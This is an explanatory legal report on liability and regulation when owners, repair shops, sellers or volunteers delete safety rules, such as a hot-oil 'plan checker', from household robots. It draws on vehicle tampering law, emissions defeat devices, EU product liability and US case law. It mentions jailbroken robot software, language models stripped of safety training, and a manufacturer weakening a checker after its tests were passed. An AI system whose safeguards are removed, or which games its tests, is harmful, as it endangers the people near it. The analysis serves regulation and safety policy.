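The US federal ban on disabling vehicle safety equipment doesn't mention owners. In a letter interpreting the law, the road safety regulator NHTSA explains that the ban doesn't apply to people who modify their own vehicles. It does apply to businesses, including those that only customise vehicles, even if the owner asks for the change. An owner can therefore disconnect an airbag without breaking this federal law, but generally can't pay a mechanic to do it. States can still set their own rules for owners.

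A similar law for robots would let an owner delete the oil rule but forbid a shop from doing it for $50. It would probably stop many owners who lack the skill or patience to delete the rule themselves, as long as nobody published a simple tool, but it would do little to stop hobbyists.

The vehicle law doesn't apply to household robots, and extending it to them wouldn't immediately protect plan checkers. The law covers only equipment installed to meet a federal safety standard, and no such standard requires a household robot to have a plan checker. Regulators would first have to decide what a checker must do.

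### Emissions law and how governments enforce it

The Clean Air Act forbids anyone, including an owner, to knowingly remove or disable a vehicle's emission controls. It also forbids making, selling or installing defeat devices, which are hardware or software whose principal effect is to bypass those controls.

Before adjustments for inflation, the Clean Air Act's maximum civil penalty was $25,000 per vehicle for a manufacturer or dealer who tampered with emission controls and $2,500 for anyone else. Sellers of defeat devices faced up to $2,500 per part. A company that sold 20,000 of them, about the average in the diesel trade described earlier, could face up to $50 million in penalties. Bringing 20,000 separate cases against the buyers would be impractical.

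Manufacturers can break this law too. In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges over software that cheated emissions tests. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and agreed to pay another $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. A robot manufacturer might likewise be tempted to weaken a checker after it passed its tests so that customers would be interrupted less often.

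Enforcement against sellers of defeat devices has recently weakened. In January 2025, the government announced a civil settlement with a seller of car and truck parts, according to EPA's *Meyer Distributing Clean Air Act Settlement Summary* (2025). That November, President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a diesel mechanic who had served seven months in prison for conspiring to disable emission controls.

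In January 2026, the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to drop all pending criminal cases over the sale of defeat devices and bring no new ones. CBS News reported that this could affect more than a dozen cases and over 20 investigations. Two months later, a court ended the probation of Rudy's Performance Parts, which had already been convicted, and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines. The company's lawyers, Sidley (2026), say the government didn't oppose the request.

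Lawyers appealing a body shop owner's conviction argued that tampering with diagnostic software could be a civil violation but not a crime, because the Clean Air Act doesn't require anyone to maintain that software. The Justice Department changed its policy to adopt this argument before the appeals court had ruled, though career lawyers at EPA disagreed. Legislators writing a law for robots could avoid this dispute by explicitly requiring safety software to keep working after the sale.

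The ban on emissions defeat devices hasn't changed. The Justice Department said it would still bring civil cases "when appropriate", according to E&E News' *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’*. But a seller may treat a civil penalty as a business cost, which is harder to do with a prison sentence. A robot manufacturer that relies on such a law instead of a technical lock could lose much of its protection when the government changes its priorities.

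### Rules written for robots

The clearest robot-specific proposals concern weapons. A Massachusetts bill first introduced in 2023, with support from Boston Dynamics, would ban making, modifying, selling or operating robots with mounted weapons, with exceptions for the military and some others. Federal law already forbids flying drones that carry dangerous weapons without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration.

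Both cover private owners as well as businesses. It makes more sense to ban owners from arming a robot than from running one without a plan checker, because few households have a good reason to arm a robot, and a witness can see a rifle but not a missing plan checker. A weapons ban also wouldn't cover the pan of oil, an ordinary object that becomes dangerous because of where the robot takes it.

China's new standards for humanoids recommend a maximum speed near people, starting in April 2027. The recommendation may influence what manufacturers build, but it doesn't forbid owners from changing the limit afterwards.

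### Why sellers are easier to reach than owners

| Law | Manufacturers | Businesses that sell or fit changes | Private owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Must protect safety software and record changes | Take on the manufacturer's duties if they make a substantial modification | Exempt when modifying their own machine for their own use |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, from 11 December 2027 | Must block changes the user hasn't authorised | Can take on the manufacturer's duties if they supply the modified product | No duty if they keep it at home |
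| US vehicle safety law | Must not disable required equipment | Repair businesses must not disable it, even at the owner's request | Exempt from the federal ban |
| US Clean Air Act | Must not use or sell defeat devices | Must not sell or install them | Must not tamper, but face lower penalties |

Only the laws in the first two rows could apply to an ordinary home robot, and neither prohibits the owner from deleting a safety rule.

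Sellers are easier to investigate than owners because they advertise, take payments and keep records, and an investigator can buy the product and test it. To catch an owner, the authorities would usually need to inspect a robot in a private home, with no outward sign that anything was wrong. They would also have to tell the neighbour's deleted oil rule from a harmless repair.

A ban on selling workarounds can reduce accidents even if some owners get round it. In the earlier example with invented numbers, 5,400 casual owners installed a published workaround, and accidents rose from 17 a year to 71. If a sales ban halved the number of casual owners who used it, accidents would fall to 44 a year. That assumes they had to buy the workaround or pay someone to install it. If a free version were just as easy to use, the ban might have almost no effect.

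### Free software posted online

The European Union's Machinery Regulation doesn't directly cover an owner who removes a robot's safety guardrails. It applies to products that someone supplies as part of a business, even "free of charge". It can therefore cover a company that gives away robot software to attract customers, but it probably doesn't cover a hobbyist who shares a program without any business purpose.

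This regulation might not cover even a commercial program that deletes a plan checker. Software sold separately counts as a safety component if its purpose is to perform a safety function, but this program's purpose is to remove one. The owner, not the publisher, modifies the robot by installing the program, and the owner is exempt. A company that sells a plan checker could therefore have more duties under the regulation than one that sells a program for deleting it.

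US emissions law is broader because it bans making a defeat device as well as selling one. Someone who writes such software and gives it away might therefore break the law, though prosecutors have usually pursued businesses. The ban applies only if defeating the controls is a principal effect. If legislators copied that requirement for robots, the law would cover a program that only deletes the oil rule, but it might not cover the free software for Unitree's Go1, which removed safety features only as a side effect. A broader ban could make it illegal to publish any robot planner without a checker, which is how the main open robot models are released.

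American courts also treat computer code as speech, which limits what legislators can ban but doesn't protect every program. In 2001, a federal appeals court upheld an order forbidding a hacker magazine to post or link to DeCSS, a free program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court reasoned that copyright law banned such tools because of what they did, not because of any idea they expressed. Copies of DeCSS remained available elsewhere.

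Websites that host free software may be easier to regulate than the people who write it. Closing the three busiest accounts that 10a Labs found would have removed about half of the repackaged language models without safety training, at least until someone uploaded them again. Casual owners depend on easy downloads more than experts do, so removing the best-known copies could prevent some accidents even if experts could still find the software.

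Hosting sites would need a narrow rule, because if they had to remove every program that can bypass a robot's lock, they would also remove the tools owners use to fit a new camera or investigate what the robot records. A rule limited to programs advertised for disabling a safety function would spare most of those tools, but a publisher could avoid it by describing the same program as a repair kit.

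## Who is liable when a modified robot hurts someone?

An owner who deletes a robot's safety rules may have to pay for harm the robot causes afterwards, even if deleting them broke no safety law. Courts mostly decide who pays under one of two rules. Under strict liability, a manufacturer has to pay if the victim proves that its product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, even if the manufacturer was careful. Under negligence law, anyone, including a private owner, has to pay if the victim proves that they failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury.

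New EU rules on strict liability cover manufacturers and some businesses that alter robots, but probably not an owner who deletes a safety rule at home. A child burned by that owner's robot would usually have to rely on national negligence law and on the owner having money or insurance.

### The new EU directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that businesses place on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Robots that reached the market earlier stay under a 1985 directive, so two neighbours with the same model could have different rights.

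The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud. Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use only for work, and loss of private data. Manufacturers can't limit their liability by contract. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues expect the changes to lead to more claims (*EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025).

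The EU Product Liability Directive works through national laws, which EU countries have to pass by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't use the directive directly against a company, but courts have to interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

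### What counts as the manufacturer's control

A manufacturer normally doesn't have to pay if it proves that the defect probably wasn't there when the product went on the market (Article 11(1)(c)). If a robot left the factory with a working oil rule and its owner deleted the rule, the manufacturer would use this defence.

Article 11(2) removes the defence if the defect results from one of four causes within the "manufacturer's control": software, a missing update needed to keep the product safe, a substantial modification, or a digital service that the product depends on. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it changes the product or adds a component, consents to someone else doing so, or can supply software updates.

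It isn't clear whether a manufacturer is liable when an owner deletes a safety rule. The preamble to the approved text of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) suggests that the deletion is outside the manufacturer's control. It treats software as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer supplies it or consents to someone else supplying it, and a manufacturer does neither when an owner deletes a rule. On a broader reading, the ability to send updates, which most manufacturers of home robots have, puts all the software on the robot within their control. If so, they could be liable for whatever their customers delete.

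German lawmakers faced the same problem. Under the government's bill (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), a manufacturer stays liable for later software defects if the manufacturer still controls the product. The Bundesrat (2026), Germany's upper house, objected that this went further than the directive and asked for wording that requires the cause of the defect to be within the manufacturer's control. The Bundesrat's reading fits the directive better, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

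A manufacturer also doesn't consent to a change merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. So Unitree doesn't consent to every planner that owners install just by selling EDU models that accept owners' programs. A manufacturer would be consenting if it advertised a planner as part of the robot and sent buyers to another company's website to download it. The preamble gives a similar example, in which a television's manufacturer is liable for defects in the television's video app.

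### Four ways to lose the oil rule

Suppose a company sells a household robot in Germany in 2027 with a rule that keeps hot oil away from children. Someone removes the rule, and the robot spills oil on a visiting child.

| How the rule disappeared | Is the person who removed it, or helped remove it, strictly liable? | Negligence claim against that person |
|---|---|---|
| The owner deletes it at home | Probably not | Strong |
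| A repair shop deletes it for €50 | Uncertain | Strong |
| A company sells robots without it | Yes, if the change is a substantial modification | Strong |
| A volunteer publishes code that deletes it | No | Usually weak |

Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes its manufacturer if they then make it available on the market or put it into service. Making a product available means supplying it in the course of business, and putting it into service means using it for the first time in the course of business. An owner who deletes the safety rule and keeps the robot at home does neither, so they don't become its manufacturer under Article 8(2).

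A lawyer for the child could object that the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who makes a product for their own use. The lawyer could also argue that, under the preamble, a product counts as made available or put into service at the moment someone substantially modifies it through a software update. Neither objection seems strong enough. A manufacturer escapes liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, which a private owner could easily prove. The sentence about updates seems to set the date of a change, not to turn private use into business. The same reasoning should protect someone who builds a robot arm at home, even though machinery law treats that person as a manufacturer.

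A childminder who deletes the rule from a robot they use at work is in a weaker legal position, because that use is commercial and the preamble treats a substantially modified product as a new one.

The directive leaves national negligence law in place, and the child would have a good case against a private owner who knew what the rule was for and deleted it anyway. The case would be harder if the rule disappeared as a side effect of installing a new planner, as safety features did on unlocked Go1 robot dogs. The child would also lose the directive's help with evidence. Under the directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered. A negligence claim against the owner depends on ordinary national rules, and the owner has the robot. If the robot kept a tamper-evident log, it could show what happened.

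**The repair shop** acts commercially, but it's unclear whether returning a customer's own robot counts as supplying it. It's also unclear whether deleting the rule is a substantial modification, because the directive takes that term from product safety laws, which define it differently. The deletion might count as one under the Machinery Regulation. But the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which covers many consumer goods, excludes changes that consumers make for their own use or ask someone else to make for them. If a court applied that law, the shop probably wouldn't count as a manufacturer.

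The Bundesrat wanted the German law to state that a business doesn't become a manufacturer merely by installing, maintaining or repairing products for other people. This would reassure a shop that replaces a broken camera, but it wouldn't clearly help one that deletes the oil rule, because the proposal protected repairs that leave a product's risks unchanged and kept the exception for substantial modifications. Whether or not the shop that deletes the rule counts as a manufacturer, it could also be negligent, since a professional should foresee the danger.

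**The seller** is the most exposed to liability. A company that buys robots, substantially modifies them by removing a safety rule and resells them becomes their manufacturer. A new ten-year period for victims' claims starts when the altered robot goes on the market. The company can't protect itself by telling buyers that the rule is gone, because its contract with a buyer can't limit a victim's rights, and a warning doesn't make a defective product safe. Someone who sells a single altered robot second-hand probably isn't acting commercially, but could be negligent for not mentioning the change.

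**The volunteer** is exempt because the directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting code on a public site isn't commercial in itself, but charging for the software is, and so is collecting users' personal data for anything except improving the software's security or compatibility. The preamble doesn't mention donations. Accepting voluntary donations probably doesn't make the software commercial, but giving early access only to paying supporters looks much more like charging for it.

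If a company builds a volunteer's code into robots it sells, the company is liable for defects in the code and the volunteer isn't. The exemption for free and open-source software may not protect companies that publish open-weight models, because a company can act commercially even when it charges nothing. Some of these models also come with restrictions on use, so they may not count as free and open-source.

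A negligence claim against the volunteer would usually be difficult, because the owner chose to install the program. It would be easier if the volunteer had hidden that the program deleted safety rules. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a published workaround caused 54 extra accidents a year. If the volunteer isn't liable, each victim would have to pursue a different owner.

### If the manufacturer made removal easy

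The child's lawyers might prefer to sue the manufacturer, which probably has more money than the owner. Their best argument is that the robot was defective from the start because anyone could remove the rule. If a court agreed, the manufacturer couldn't argue that the defect arose later.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. The court must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which according to the preamble can include "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Deleting an annoying rule seems to qualify. No general EU law forbids it, and a manufacturer that has read the research on factory guards should expect some owners to do it. The manufacturer would reply that foreseeable use covers misuse only if it is "not unreasonable", and that deliberately deleting a child-safety rule is unreasonable.

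Liability would probably depend on how the manufacturer designed the robot. If its app has a switch that turns off the oil rule to avoid interruptions, the manufacturer has practically invited owners to use it. If an owner had to replace a circuit board to turn the rule off, the manufacturer could argue that it had done enough. How the company presents the robot also matters, because people are entitled to expect more protection from a robot advertised as a family cook than from a kit for programmers.

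The Machinery Regulation's rules against tampering could decide the case if they apply to the robot. If the child's lawyers prove that the manufacturer ignored a mandatory requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court must presume that the robot was defective. According to the preamble, failing to equip a product with a legally required log counts as ignoring such a requirement. The manufacturer can still try to prove that the robot was safe enough.

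If the robot was defective, the manufacturer must compensate the visiting child in full despite the owner's deletion (Article 13(1)), though national law may let it recover some of the money from the owner. If the oil burns the owner instead, the court can reduce or refuse compensation because the owner was partly at fault. The owner's own child should still receive full compensation, since a child isn't responsible for a parent's actions.

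### Does it pay to stop supplying updates?

Suppose two companies sell identical robots in 2027. Alpha keeps the ability to send updates, while Beta permanently gives it up. In 2030, researchers discover that the oil rule doesn't recognise oil in a glass jug.

If Alpha doesn't correct the rule and a child gets burned, it can be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update. A court would also judge the robot by the safety people could expect in 2030, because the robot was still under Alpha's control. According to the German government's reasons for its bill, a manufacturer in this position has to follow scientific progress and adapt its product to new safety requirements.

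A court would judge Beta's robot by the standards of 2027. Beta could also use the development risk defence if science couldn't have detected the flaw at that time. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that have kept this defence in their new laws or drafts, including Germany. Finland's draft leaves it out.

So under the directive, Beta benefits from giving up control, at least when a flaw comes to light later. The directive doesn't itself require anyone to supply updates. The Cyber Resilience Act will partly correct this by requiring manufacturers to fix security flaws, normally for at least five years, in connected products sold from December 2027. A court could also decide that a home robot that nobody can update was defective from the start.

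Alpha also isn't liable for a missing update if it supplies a corrected rule and the owner doesn't install it, so it has good reason to record which robots received the update. The bigger danger is that a company that has stopped selling a model could try to end its responsibility by unlocking the robots and giving up its ability to update them. Children would then be left without a company that could correct the oil rule.

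### Removed guards in American courts

In the United States, product liability law varies by state. Many states follow a principle that the American Law Institute, an organisation of lawyers and judges, published in 1965. Under this principle, a business that sells a defective product is strictly liable if the product reaches the user without substantial change. Manufacturers therefore often defend themselves by showing that someone altered the product after the sale.

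The leading case on removed guards is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice*, which New York's highest court decided in 1980. Reed-Prentice sold a plastics moulding machine with a safety gate. The factory that bought it cut a hole in the gate to mould beads onto a long cord, and a worker's hand went through the hole into the machine. The court held that Reed-Prentice wasn't liable for the design, even if it could have foreseen the change. On this reasoning, a robot manufacturer in New York wouldn't be liable for the design of a robot whose owner had deleted a well-designed safety rule.

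New York's courts have since limited this defence. In 1986, the same court allowed a claim involving a forklift with a detachable overhead guard to proceed because the manufacturer might have deliberately designed the forklift to work without the guard. The same reasoning could apply to a robot whose manufacturer provides a switch for turning off its plan checker.

The court went further in *Liriano v. Hobart* in 1998. A 17-year-old grocery worker lost a hand in a meat grinder after someone had removed its guard. Hobart, the manufacturer, knew that many customers removed these guards and had started putting warnings on later machines. The court held that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn about the danger of a foreseeable alteration, even if the alteration protects it from a design-defect claim. The jury assigned Hobart 5% of the responsibility and the employer 95%. A second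 jury then found the worker partly responsible.

Some other states, including New Jersey, also allow claims that a manufacturer should have designed the product to prevent a foreseeable alteration. A robot manufacturer that sells nationwide can't rely on New York's more lenient rule.

After *Liriano*, a robot manufacturer should at least warn owners what could happen if they delete a rule. The robot's software can show this warning when an owner deletes one, at almost no cost. The warning would help the manufacturer less in the EU, where it can't make up for a dangerous design. In the United States as well, a private owner or volunteer programmer would normally face only a negligence claim, because strict liability applies to businesses that sell products.

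### Insurance

A successful claim against an owner is worth only as much as the owner or an insurer can pay. Many households have liability insurance, either as part of home insurance, as in the United States, or as a separate policy, as in Germany. These policies often cover accidents at home but exclude business use and deliberate harm. The exclusion for deliberate harm probably wouldn't apply to an owner who deleted the oil rule without intending to burn anyone.

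Many policies also exclude injuries to members of the policyholder's household. Under such a policy, the insurer would pay for the visiting child's burns but not for those of the owner's child, who probably spends far more time near the robot.

An insurer could refuse to cover robots whose owners have removed a safety function. This would encourage owners to keep the checker, but it would leave people injured by the most dangerous robots without compensation. Compulsory car insurance in the EU largely avoids this problem. The insurer generally has to pay the victim first and can then try to recover the money from a driver who broke the terms of the policy.

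*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice to German insurance brokers, warns that the new product liability law could leave gaps in companies' existing insurance, and Reed Smith advises companies to review their policies. In the United States, a company that writes standard policy wording introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A repair shop whose insurer adopted them might not be covered if a robot following a language model's plan hurts someone.

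In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register for advanced robots. In 2020, Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for people and companies that operate high-risk AI systems. This could have made some private owners strictly liable, depending on which robots counted as high-risk. The Commission instead proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made negligence easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers disagree about bringing such rules back.

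Some countries already impose strict liability on private owners of things other than robots. In Germany, the keeper of a pet dog is liable if it bites a visitor, even if the keeper was not careless, and several German states require dog owners to have insurance. The owner of a robot dog has no such duty. *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern* (Hausding, 2026) reports that the German parliament was due to vote in July 2026 on a similar rule for keepers of e-scooters, meant to make it easier for accident victims to claim compensation.

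Compulsory insurance for robots might be cheap. In the invented example, 100,000 robots caused 100 accidents a year when nothing stopped owners from removing the checker. If each accident cost €50,000, insurance would cost €50 per robot each year, before the insurer's expenses. A lock that reduced accidents to 17 would lower this to €8.50. These figures leave out deliberate injuries, which a compensation fund might have to cover. The directive allows countries to set up such funds for victims of defective products when nobody is liable or the liable person can't pay.

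An insurer could also charge according to risk. All 100 accidents came from the 10,000 robots whose owners had removed the checker without meaning any harm. If only those owners paid, each would owe €500 a year, which might persuade some of them to reinstall it. A register of robots would list each one's owner but not the software it was running. Unless the insurer could check the software, it would have to ask the owners, who could each save €500 a year by lying.
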